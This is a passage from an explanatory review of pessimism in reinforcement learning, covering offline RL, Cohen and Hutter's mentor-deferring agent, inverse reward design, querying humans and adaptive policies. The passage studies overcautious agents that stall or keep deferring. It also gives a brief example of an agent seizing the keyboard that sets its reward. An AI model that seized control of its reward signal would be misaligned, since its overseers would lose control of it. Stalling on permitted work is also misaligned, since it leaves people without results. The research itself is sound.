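The same tendency is harmful if the data are biased against what the user wants. The researchers warn that in this case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. Suppose every trip in a delivery robot's logs crosses the flower bed, and the owner adds a penalty for crossing it. If the robot's penalty for leaving its data is larger than the owner's penalty, it will keep crossing the flowers. Double robustness doesn't help here, because the data don't cover an optimal policy. The researchers give the same warning about racial and gender biases in data, which a designer can't easily correct by changing the reward labels.

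### Avoiding what has never happened

In a complicated world, an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so data support is a poor guide to what is familiar. Cohen and Hutter instead consider whether a kind of event has happened before (*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, 2020). Their agent is a mathematical ideal that would need far too much computation to run.

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a number β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over those models. Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The agent uses two of them if β is 0.8, three if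 β is 0.9 and all four if β is 0.95.

The agent also has a mentor, perhaps a person, who can choose actions for it. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples a world model and a guess at the mentor's policy, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

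Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking tends to zero. Their safety result covers events up to a chosen level of computational complexity. Designers can choose the list of world models so that, for any such event, some β below 1 makes the probability as close to 1 as they like that the agent will never cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it. Designers need a limit on the event's complexity, but they don't have to know how to define the event.

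This can work because the agent considers a changed version of the true world model in which all rewards are zero once the event has happened. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can lower the changed model's probability relative to the true model's. If the changed model's probability stays above 0.001 and β is 0.999, the agent can't leave it out, because the models left out have a total probability below 0.001. Any action that causes the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will either find something better or ask its mentor. A more complex event takes longer to describe, so the changed model usually starts with a lower probability and β has to be higher.

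The results assume that the true environment is on the agent's list of world models. The results about performance also assume that the mentor's policy is on a list of possible policies and that the rewards the agent really receives stay above some positive number. The results don't require the environment to stay the same over time or the agent to be able to recover from its mistakes.

Cohen's forum post about the work, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), gives an example in which an agent is unsure what determines its reward. The reward might depend on how satisfied its operators are, or on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. If the agent gave enough weight to the second possibility, it might try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that still considers both possible would expect seizing the keyboard to displease the operators,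 so the plan would have a low worst-case value.

The guarantee covers only events that an action causes immediately. Starting something that will probably lead to a disaster later counts as a different event, which may be more complex and so require a higher β. The guarantee no longer applies once the mentor has caused the event. Cohen also writes in the post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might not be very useful.

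### What protection requires

Both approaches depend on having a familiar course of action that is acceptable. An offline learner needs an acceptable policy that can stay within its data for the whole task. If a delivery robot's logs all stop at the garden gate, and every delivery goes through the gate, any policy that delivers something has to leave the data. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, the mentor provides the acceptable course of action.

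The familiar options also have to be decent by the true reward. A good average isn't enough, because a wrong reward can lead the learner to choose the worst policy that stays inside the data, as happened with the mixed halfcheetah data. Stopping recordings at failures, deleting dangerous steps and marking successes all remove bad options before the learner can choose them. Each requires somebody to recognise a failure, a danger or a success, but not to score it.

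Finally, the unfamiliar options have to be worse on average than the familiar ones, though they needn't be bad in most cases. In the fork-in-the-road example, a chance of harm above about 13% was enough to make the known route better on average. The average should include only the unfamiliar routes that the wrong reward would lead the agent to take, which may be worse than most if the reward for them is too high. An offline dataset can't show whether this condition holds, because it contains no examples of how the unfamiliar options turn out.

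## When does pessimism about reward stall the agent?

In the opening drawing of the inverse reward design paper, the robot heads for a pot of gold because Alice's reward function includes gold. If she had forgotten gold, as she forgot lava, a risk-averse robot would have avoided it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

No setting of the planner can fix this. If the training map contained neither lava nor gold, Alice's proxy is equally uninformative about both. With the same prior for each, the robot ends up with the same probabilities for both weights, so any planning rule based on those probabilities that lets it collect the gold would also let it drive into the lava.

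A robot that forgoes one pot of gold can still finish its errand, but it loses more when caution stops the errand itself. This can happen in four ways. Reaching the goal may require crossing unfamiliar ground. Every option may be unacceptable under at least one hypothesis about the reward. Caution may keep the agent from making the observations that would end its uncertainty. Finally, an agent that starts from a pessimistic policy may improve slowly, or even get worse, once it begins to interact with its environment.

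### The goal lies across unfamiliar ground

Suppose the only route to a target crosses two dirt cells and one cell of unknown terrain. As in the lava example, dirt has a weight of −1 and the unknown terrain −10, 0 or +10. Staying put is worth 0. If the target is worth R, the worst case for crossing is R − 12, so a worst-case planner sets off if R is above 12. If the lowest weight it considers is −100, R has to exceed 102. Unknown terrain therefore stalls the planner only if the worst total penalty it considers for the route is at least as large as the target's value.

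An offline learner faces a similar barrier, since its data have to cover at least one good policy. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes coverage of one optimal policy as arguably the least a learner needs to estimate the best possible return accurately. If the only optimal route has 20 steps, a log that covers 19 of them thousands of times but never the remaining one doesn't meet this requirement. A learner might still fill the gap if the missing step resembles others in the log.

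Having little data can have the same effect as having none. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies single choices between options with noisy rewards. Its pessimistic rule uses the same c/√n penalty as the earlier example with a familiar and a rare action. For 100 options and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives c ≈ 3.9. The agent then chooses a thoroughly familiar option worth 0.2 over any option tried fewer than 24 times, even one with an average reward of 1.

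Xiao and colleagues built problems of this kind with 100 options. The best option, or the ten best, appeared only rarely in the data, and all the others appeared about equally often. The pessimistic rule did worse than an optimistic rule that added the same amount to each average.

### No option is acceptable under every hypothesis

An agent can also stall in familiar states if it doesn't know what its user would mind. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) use the example of a robot whose user tells it to turn off a switch in a room with a carpet and other things it might disturb on its way. The researchers want the robot to change only the features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. Their baseline is the best policy with no side effects.

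Suppose the robot can reach the switch only by crossing the carpet or moving a box. The user minds one of these but not the other, and the robot doesn't know which. Either route could be the one the user minds, so the pessimistic robot stays where it is.

Under a rule that allows only permitted changes, the robot stays put however much the switch is worth. If it instead treated an unwanted side effect as a loss of 20 points, it would set off for any switch worth more than 20.

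Such a rule also becomes more restrictive as tasks get longer. If a user has permitted 90% of the changes a robot might make, and a task requires ten changes picked at random, there is a 35% chance that the user has permitted all ten. For thirty changes, the chance is about 4%.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh address this situation in a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. When every policy has some side effect that the robot doesn't know is safe, the robot has to ask about those side effects, using as few questions as possible to either find a safe policy or prove that none exists. If the user minds both the carpet and the box, no safe route exists and the robot is right to stay, though someone who sees only that it isn't moving can't tell this case from a stall.

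### When waiting has a cost

In all these examples, the robot could fall back on staying put because staying was worth 0 under every hypothesis. Suppose every exit from a room has a worst case of −20. The robot stays, since staying is worth 0. Now add a hypothesis under which each step of delay gives a reward of −5. If the robot plans over five steps, staying has a worst case of −25, so it leaves. The robot can fall back on staying put only if no hypothesis heavily penalizes delay.

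The length of the plan matters too. Over three steps, staying has a worst case of −15, which is still better than −20. A robot that always plans three steps ahead and then replans will never leave. If it really does lose 5 for each step of delay, it will have lost 500 after a hundred steps.

Even the five-step planner may not leave promptly. Suppose an exit is worth 10 if harmless, and the robot considers the two hypotheses in the table.

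| Plan | Exits harmful, delay free | Exits harmless, delay costs 5 per step | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay for all five steps | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| Leave at once | −20 | 10 | −20 |
| Wait four steps, then leave | −20 | −10 | −20 |

Leaving at once and leaving after four steps have the same worst case, so the planner ranks them equally. If it breaks the tie in favour of waiting and makes a new five-step plan after each step, it will never leave. A third hypothesis, under which the exits are harmful and delay is penalised, would break the tie. Waiting four steps before leaving would then have a worst case of −40, so the robot would leave at once.

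The choice of reference point can also remove the penalty for delay from the calculation. If the designer sets the value of staying to zero under every hypothesis, leaving at once scores −20 under the first hypothesis in the table and 35 under the second. The robot stays because the worst case is −20 for leaving and 0 for staying. Setting the initial state to zero, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, is sensible for a car in a car park but would stop a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

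### Caution that keeps the agent ignorant

An agent that can still act could try the rare action the three extra times it needed in the earlier count-based example, but it never will if it chooses by the same penalised score. The familiar action starts at 0.50 and the rare one at 0.40. After 10,000 tries, the familiar action scores 0.59 and the rare one still scores 0.40, so the agent has become more certain of a choice that may be wrong.

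Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) named this problem pessimistic underexploration in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*. They studied soft actor-critic and TD3, two widely used methods that learn while acting in the environment. Both methods train two networks to estimate an action's value and use the lower estimate, which counteracts the tendency to overrate actions. If the networks estimate 5 and 9, they value the action at 5. This equals the mean of 7 minus half the gap between the estimates, so using the lower estimate works as an uncertainty penalty.

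The agent then shifts its policy toward actions whose lower estimate is high. If this estimate has a peak in the wrong place, the policy settles there and varies its actions less and less. The agent could discover the mistake only by trying actions far from the peak, which it has almost stopped taking. Soft actor-critic's reward for random actions keeps the policy from narrowing completely. Ciosek and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the agent needs to explore more widely around a false peak.

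To check whether this happens in practice, they plotted the lower estimate and the policy for six randomly chosen states from the training of a simulated four-legged robot. One of the six plots shows the problem, so it does occur, but six states are too few to tell how common it is.

Stronger evidence comes from their alternative method, optimistic actor-critic, which still learns its policy from a low estimate but uses a high one to choose which actions to try. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, its average return was 5,033, compared with 4,586 for soft actor-critic, and the 90% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The two methods did equally well on a simulated walker, and the results on a cheetah were too noisy to compare.

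The new method also differs from soft actor-critic in other ways, such as shifting its trial actions in one direction instead of spreading them evenly around its current policy. The researchers therefore tested a version that kept the shift but used the low estimate to choose its direction. This version did worse on the humanoid task, but the difference on the other tasks was small or absent. Pessimism seems to have held back exploration, mainly on the hardest task.

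The agent that explored better also learned a more pessimistic policy. In the humanoid comparison, it trained its policy on the mean estimate minus 2.54 times half the gap, whereas soft actor-critic subtracts half the gap once. With estimates of 5 and 9, the new method would use a value of about 1.9 to train its policy and about 15.7 to explore. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed a related method that adds optimism at the start of training and gradually removes it, so the final policy is as pessimistic as before.

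These agents observe their rewards, so they learn something about an unfamiliar state's value by visiting it once. Alice's robot doesn't observe the true reward, so it could drive through lava and still not know whether she minds, unless it got some evidence from her.

### A pessimistic start to learning

Many researchers train an agent offline, then let it improve through a limited amount of interaction. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) note in *Cal-QL* that, counterintuitively, better offline methods in earlier results tended to produce agents that improved less once interaction began. They tested four offline methods on a task in which a robot uses camera images to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, with a second object present as a distraction. After offline training, all four had a normalised return of about 0.5.

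Three of the methods then improved only slowly. The fourth, conservative Q-learning, first lost much of what it had learned offline, needed a large amount of interaction to get back to its starting level, and only then improved further.

Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the drop to the scale of the agent's value estimates. Conservative Q-learning had pushed these far below the true returns, even on average over the actions in the dataset. Suppose the robot's usual action returns 0.5 but the agent values it at −5. If the robot tries a clumsy action that returns 0.1, that action looks much better than the usual one, and the policy shifts toward it. Pessimism about the familiar action has driven the agent away from it. The agent recovers once it has corrected its estimate for the usual action.

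Performance recovered while the estimates were rising to the true range, which fits this explanation. The proposed remedy, calibrated Q-learning, also works as the explanation predicts. It stops lowering an estimate once the estimate falls below the return of a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. If that policy returns 0.3, the agent values its usual action at 0.3 or more, so the clumsy action no longer looks better. An action that returns 0.4 could still mislead the agent. Calibrated Q-learning did better than earlier methods on 9 of 11 benchmark tasks.

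### Is the amount of pessimism to blame?

The obvious remedy for an agent stalled by pessimism is to use less of it. Several researchers have linked excessive pessimism to poor generalisation, and Lyu, Ma and colleagues argued in 2022 that pessimism should be as mild as possible. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) dispute this for agents that have to act in environments they weren't trained in. They argue that whether the pessimism respects the symmetries of the task matters more than how mild it is.

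The example is a two-jointed arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The arm's shoulder is at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, in training, and can be anywhere on the circle in testing. The right movement depends on where the arm is relative to the centre, so rotating the whole scene shouldn't change the value of any action.

Suppose the best action has a true value of 1.0 and the next best 0.8. If the agent underestimates both by 10 at all four positions, its estimates are −9.0 and −9.2, and the best action still ranks first. If it underestimates only the best action, by 0.1 at one position, that action still ranks first in training. But the network has learned that an action's value changes with rotation, and it may rank the actions wrongly at positions between those four.

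The researchers prove two results about networks trained to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values:

- If the values are symmetric and the best action leads by a large enough margin, the agent acts optimally in the new environments with high probability, however large the underestimates are.
- In some problems, a mildly pessimistic but asymmetric set of values is certain to lead to suboptimal behaviour in the new environments, while a far more pessimistic symmetric set leads to optimal behaviour.

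The second result covers only problems that the researchers constructed to make asymmetric values fail. Both results assume that the networks are infinitely wide and that the values produce optimal behaviour in training, so the researchers also trained ordinary networks on the arm task, with 50 runs per setting. The table gives average returns, where the best possible return is about 1.

| Largest underestimate | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, new positions | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, new positions |
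|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

More pessimism did no harm with symmetric values and seemed to help, perhaps because it widened the best action's lead, but with asymmetric values it made the agent worse at new positions. The clearest comparison is at an underestimate of 1, where both agents were perfect in training, but at new positions the agent with symmetric values scored 0.99 and the one with asymmetric values scored 0.68. At 10, the agent with asymmetric values also failed in training, so its low score at new positions isn't purely a failure to generalise.

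The amount of pessimism matters if the pessimism is uneven across behaviors. Li and colleagues' four-legged robot often stood still when the penalty was large. To see how this can happen, suppose walking is worth 1 more than standing still, but the networks disagree by 0.5 about walking and by 0.1 about standing. The penalty on walking then exceeds the penalty on standing by 0.4 times the coefficient, so the robot stops walking once the coefficient is above 2.5. If the networks disagreed equally about both, no coefficient would make it stop.

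Offline data usually make pessimism uneven, because people record some situations more often than others. Weltevrede and colleagues tried to correct this in another experiment on the arm, with all the data from a single shoulder position. They used implicit Q-learning and added copies of the scenes rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They either trained the policy on these copies as extra data, or penalised it for giving different outputs for a scene and its rotated copy.

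| Source of the data | No rotated copies | Copies as extra data | Penalty for different outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The penalty for different outputs enforces the symmetry whether or not the outputs are accurate, and it helped most when the data were poor. But a designer must know the symmetry in advance to use the penalty, and the researchers tested it only on this arm.

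This does not contradict the case for mild conservatism within a single environment, where an agent has to judge actions near the edge of its data. The agents also had a known objective, so they could use a symmetry to infer how an action's value carries over to a new position. Alice's robot could not have inferred the value of lava from rotations of her lawns and paths.

### Would optimism do better?

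An agent could also be optimistic and favour the options it knows least about. This sounds reckless for an agent that can't learn from the result, but Xiao and colleagues proved that in one sense it is no worse than pessimism. They considered rules that pick the option with the highest

average reward + α/√n.

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, optimistic when α is positive, and picks the highest average when α is zero. For any α within a suitable range on either side of zero, the rule's expected shortfall in the hardest problem is as small as any method can guarantee, apart from a logarithmic factor.

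For example, suppose a familiar option has an average reward of 0.5 and an almost untried one has an average reward of either 0 or 1. A pessimist always takes the familiar option and loses at most 0.5, which happens if the untried one is worth 1. An optimist always takes the untried option and also loses at most 0.5, which happens if it is worth 0.

This symmetry depends on the rewards having limits. If the untried option could be worth −20, the optimist could lose 20.5, while the pessimist could still lose only 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't support optimism for a robot that might encounter lava.

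Even with limited rewards, the two rules do well on different problems. The pessimist needs the data to cover only one good option well. The optimist needs the data to cover every option that is worse than some good one, so that it can rule them out. Suppose the data cover a random five of ten options well. There are 252 possible sets of five, and Xiao and colleagues' upper bound on the shortfall is lower for the pessimist in at least 251 of them. The possible exception is the set of the five worst options. In simulations, the share of problems in which the pessimist did best also approached 100% as the number of options grew.

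In practice, people don't choose what to record at random. A company that has only tried poor delivery routes has a dataset like the exceptional one, and pessimism will keep its robot on those routes.

Xiao and colleagues also show that any rule that does well in one problem does far worse than some other rule in another. Pessimism comes out ahead if we divide each shortfall by how hard it is to predict the value of the best option. This measure gives little weight to a large shortfall when the data contain little information about the best option. But that is also when a pessimistic agent stalls, so the measure favours pessimism partly because it gives little weight to the shortfalls caused by stalling.

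### Can an agent that doesn't know human values be both safe and useful?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a broader objection to Cohen and Hutter's agent, which avoids causing any kind of event that its mentor hasn't caused before. He doubted that a method with no knowledge of human values could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. He saw the same difficulty with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing its surroundings too much. If designers make Cohen and Hutter's agent pessimistic enough that they are confident it is safe, it may always defer to its mentor.

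Cohen himself expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts to act and to be less likely to outperform its mentor, although he hasn't proved the second point.

One reply is that the agent can't stall forever, given the proof that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor. Even an agent that only matched a skilled person could be useful if it were cheaper or faster. But the proof doesn't establish how long the agent takes to reach that level in practice, and until then the mentor has to do much of the work.

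Cohen's other reply is that the agent may not need to be so pessimistic. In his keyboard example, it only has to keep considering the hypothesis that its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction. He thinks this takes much less pessimism than a formal guarantee against every disaster of a given complexity. This is an unproven intuition, and nobody can run the agent to test it.

Shah's objection also applies, though less directly, to agents that have some evidence of what people want, such as the mentor's actions or Alice's proxy reward. This evidence is least informative in situations nobody foresaw. If a fire breaks out and the only way to save the building is something the mentor has never done, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will wait for the mentor to act first, which works if the mentor is present and quick enough.

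Shah thought it was underrated that we might avoid catastrophe just by making sure AI systems don't do drastic things in new situations, and he saw risk aversion as one way to build such a system. But he was unsure whether enough useful behaviour would remain.

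## What lets a pessimistic agent move beyond familiar states?

The robot at the fork could do better by finding out whether the shortcut does any harm. Suppose it makes the trip a hundred times. As before, the known route returns 6 per trip, and the shortcut returns either 10 on every trip (probability 0.9) or −20 on every trip (probability 0.1).

| Plan for 100 trips | Shortcut harmless | Shortcut harmful | Average |
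|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the known route | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Always take the shortcut | 1,000 | −2,000 | 700 |
| Ask someone first, then choose | 1,000 | 600 | 960 |
| Try the shortcut once, then choose | 1,000 | 574 | 957.4 |

Asking takes someone's time and trying risks causing the harm, but either one raises the average by more than a third over the best plan that involves no learning.

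A strict worst-case planner assigns no value to these options. Its worst case is 600 whether it asks or not, so it wouldn't accept even a small loss to get an answer. The robot will ask only if someone builds the question in, or if the planner judges plans by their average or their largest regret.

### Choosing what to ask

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) adds questions for the designer to inverse reward design. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, the program picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best on offer, so Alice stops adjusting the reward and doesn't notice that it has no penalty for overnight flights. Inverse reward design can infer only that she considered the $7 flight best.

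The program could learn more by asking about flights that aren't the best. For example, it could show Alice two reward functions, one that would make it buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. If she picks the second, the program learns that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

A series of small questions can also reveal more than one big one. If Alice picks the best of ten reward functions, there are only ten possible answers, but comparing them in pairs can reveal her complete ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million.

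The agent picks the query with the highest expected information gain, which is

H(answer) − average over true rewards of H(answer | true reward).

H is entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. The first term is large if the agent can't predict Alice's answer, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that comes from noise in her choices. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. If Alice would pick the first option with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, the query gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. If she would choose by tossing a coin under both, her answer is just as hard to predict, but the query gives no information.

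There are about 75 million ways to choose a query of five reward functions from a pool of 100. The researchers therefore build each query greedily, adding one reward function at a time and choosing the one that contributes the most information, which takes at most about 500 evaluations. In another type of query, Alice sets the weights of a few features herself, perhaps with sliders, while the program fixes the others.

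They tested the method on flight shopping and on a grid with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret in new environments than full inverse reward design. Actively chosen queries lowered regret substantially further, and the greedy method matched a search over 10,000 random queries.

The queries used only weighted sums of features, but the agent could infer true rewards that included hundreds of interactions between features. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became confident but still had high regret, because its hypothesis set did not include the true reward.

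These results come from answers simulated by a program that used the same formula and value of β as the agent used to interpret them, so the agent's model of Alice was exactly right. Mindermann and colleagues leave tests with real designers to future work.

Like inverse reward design, the method can't learn about features missing from the training environment. For example, on a map without lava, a query about lava's reward weight yields 0 bits of information.

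### Asking about what the agent meets in use

In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, the agent queries a person about environments it encounters after deployment. It groups these environments into batches and picks the query that is most informative across each batch. The person answers the query separately for each environment. The agent updates its probabilities over reward functions after each answer and carries them over to the next batch. If lava appears in the third batch, for example, the person can compare a route through it with a route around it. Until the answers establish lava's reward weight, the agent plans with a variance penalty or with the worst case over sampled rewards.

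These small-scale experiments, run by one author with limited computing power, used 12-by-12 grids and simulated answers. When the agent asked about a single environment, its performance approached the optimum after about 50 answers, but it never fully identified the true reward. With batches of five environments, it needed 15 or 30 answers, depending on how often it repeated queries in the same batch, and with batches of ten it needed 10.

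In another experiment, each of six batches introduced new features. Performance became optimal after about 40 answers, only slightly more than when all the features were present from the start. This is surprising, because the last batch began only after 50 answers. The explanation may be that the agent was choosing from a finite list of reward functions. Once answers about familiar features had ruled out all but one, the remaining function would also have given the agent weights for features it had never met. If the weights were independent, as in the lava example, answers about familiar features wouldn't reveal the weights of new ones, so the experiment may overstate how quickly such an agent can learn about new terrain.

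In the experiment with new features, the cautious planner's returns varied about half as much across sampled rewards as those of a planner that maximised expected reward. But while the agent was unsure of the reward, cautious planners earned much less and tended to stay near the start, which the paper calls "blindness to success". The difference in earnings disappeared at about the time the agent identified the reward. The paper also warns that a large enough variance penalty could make an agent choose a harmful action because its reward is certain.

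A query about ten environments also needs ten answers, which is a burden. The author tried using one answer for the whole batch, but the probabilities failed to converge on a single reward function. A reward function can do well in one environment and badly in another, so a single answer is ambiguous.

### Asking before an irreversible mistake

An agent can also ask what to do when it meets something unfamiliar. In the digit task, asking for help earned a fixed reward and taught the agent nothing. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor, see what they would do in that situation, and reuse the answer.

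Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which it never observes, because a high average can still leave a large chance of catastrophe. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that asking a mentor for help doesn't always prevent catastrophe. In some problems, an agent is almost certain to cause one if the share of steps on which it asks tends to zero, even though the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that has asked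 in only a few sections makes about 500,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^−12.5, or four in a million.

Two assumptions make the problem solvable. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. Second, an action the mentor takes in one situation must be almost as safe in similar situations, with the added risk growing at most in proportion to the distance between them.

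The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have. On each step it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. If the mentor has demonstrated that action in a similar enough situation, it takes the action. If not, it asks.

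The random questions limit how often the agent makes a mistake, and the similarity check limits how costly each mistake can be.

For T steps and situations described by n numbers, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's by at most an amount proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithms. The number of questions grows at most in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). If we also ignore constants, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10. With n = 10, T would have to grow by a factor of 10^42 to reduce the bound on the share of steps with questions tenfold. An agent might ask far fewer questions than these upper bounds allow, but this isn't guaranteed.

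*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell which is which.

Many earlier guarantees compare the agent with a good policy only in the states that the agent itself reaches. By that standard, an agent that has picked the bad action is doing perfectly, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state and compare their total rewards. Under similar assumptions, they prove that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both tend to zero. This holds even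 if there are infinitely many states, some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent.

The shortfall bound is again weak when situations are complicated. The bound on total shortfall over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so with n = 10, the bound on average shortfall per step falls by only about half over a million steps.

In both papers the agent learns from the mentor's actions, not from observed rewards, so the guarantees still apply if the agent has no reliable reward signal. But they only ensure that the agent does almost as well as the mentor. If the mentor always takes an unnecessarily long route, the agent learns to do the same. The similarity assumption can also fail when a hazard looks almost like safe ground but calls for a different action, in which case the agent may not ask the mentor for help.

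### Trying an option and withdrawing

If the robot's policy depends only on its current state, it can't try the shortcut once and use the result to decide whether to take it again. Each time the robot returns to the fork, it is in the same state as before, so it follows the same rule whatever happened on the last trip. Whether the shortcut is worth the risk therefore has to be decided in advance for all hundred trips.

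*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a room with four doors, one of them unlocked. A picture tells the agent which door to use. If the agent misreads the picture and follows a fixed deterministic policy, it pushes the same locked door for the rest of the episode. More pessimism doesn't help, because the agent still can't use the fact that the door didn't open, whereas an agent with an adaptive policy tries another door.

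They prove that the best fixed policy can do far worse than the best adaptive one when performance is averaged over the environments that the data leave possible. The adaptive policy needs two inputs, the current state and a weight for each hypothesis about the environment. After each step, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the observed reward and next state under that hypothesis.

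The APE-V algorithm approximates this with an ensemble of value functions. After each action, the agent compares each function's predicted value with the observed reward plus that function's estimate of what follows. The difference is the function's error, and the agent multiplies the function's weight by exp(−error²). If two functions start with equal weights and one is off by 1 while the other is exact, their normalised weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The policy then favours actions that the accurate function rates highly. Training exposes the policy to many different sets of weights, so it learns what to do for each set it might encounter.

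In the door task, the adaptive agent often got out even when only one ensemble member interpreted the picture correctly. The conservative agent did poorly when members disagreed, because one wrong value function could penalise the correct door too heavily.

The gains were smaller in other tests. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new mazes and a conservative agent solved 75%, but four training runs are too few to establish that difference firmly. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%. On D4RL data from the training history of a simulated walker, APE-V scored 82.9, against 78.7 for a pessimistic method built on the same learner. On similar data for the hopper, APE-V scored lower than that method, 98.5 against 101.8. Ghosh and colleagues describe the D4RL gains as relatively minor. They believe these datasets rarely leave the agent with several distinct strategies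 to choose from.

### Dropping the penalty altogether

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* presents NEUBAY, which learns an adaptive policy from a model without an uncertainty penalty. The paper illustrates the idea with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the data contain no plays of the second. Trained models disagree about ten times as much about the second machine, so a large enough penalty makes the agent play the first one forever. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the second machine and then commits to the better one.

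Suppose the agent needs ten tries to decide and plays 100 times in all. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent wins about 90 times, 40 more than the 50 it would have won otherwise. If the second machine pays out only 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times, four fewer than it would have.

For larger tasks, NEUBAY trains 100 models and picks one at random for each imagined trajectory. It keeps that model for the whole trajectory, so the agent can practise working out from its history which world it is in. The trajectory stops if the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. Stopping carries no penalty, unlike entering MOReL's HALT state, and the agent uses its value estimate to account for the rewards that would have followed.

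Without a penalty, the agent again risks overrating rare actions. NEUBAY counters this with long imagined trajectories, often 64 to 512 steps. The estimated return from H steps is the sum of the imagined rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value of the final state. With γ = 0.99, the final state's value has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but 0.08 after 256, so overestimating it distorts the return much less. When the researchers stopped trajectories sooner, once disagreement reached the level exceeded by a tenth of the data, the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

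NEUBAY set new best average scores on seven of 33 datasets, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. Its average for D4RL locomotion was 80.1, against 83.6 for the best conservative method. It was further behind on NeoRL (64.7 against 73.3) and on AntMaze (28.8 against 64.9), where a simulated ant must navigate a maze.

NEUBAY's performance varied with the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. The researchers tuned two settings per dataset by testing in the true environment, as is common in this field.

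They then added an uncertainty penalty to the same method, and in a separate test removed the agent's memory:

| Benchmark | No penalty | Small penalty (0.2) | Large penalty (5) | No penalty, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Robot hand (three tasks) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze (four tasks) | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

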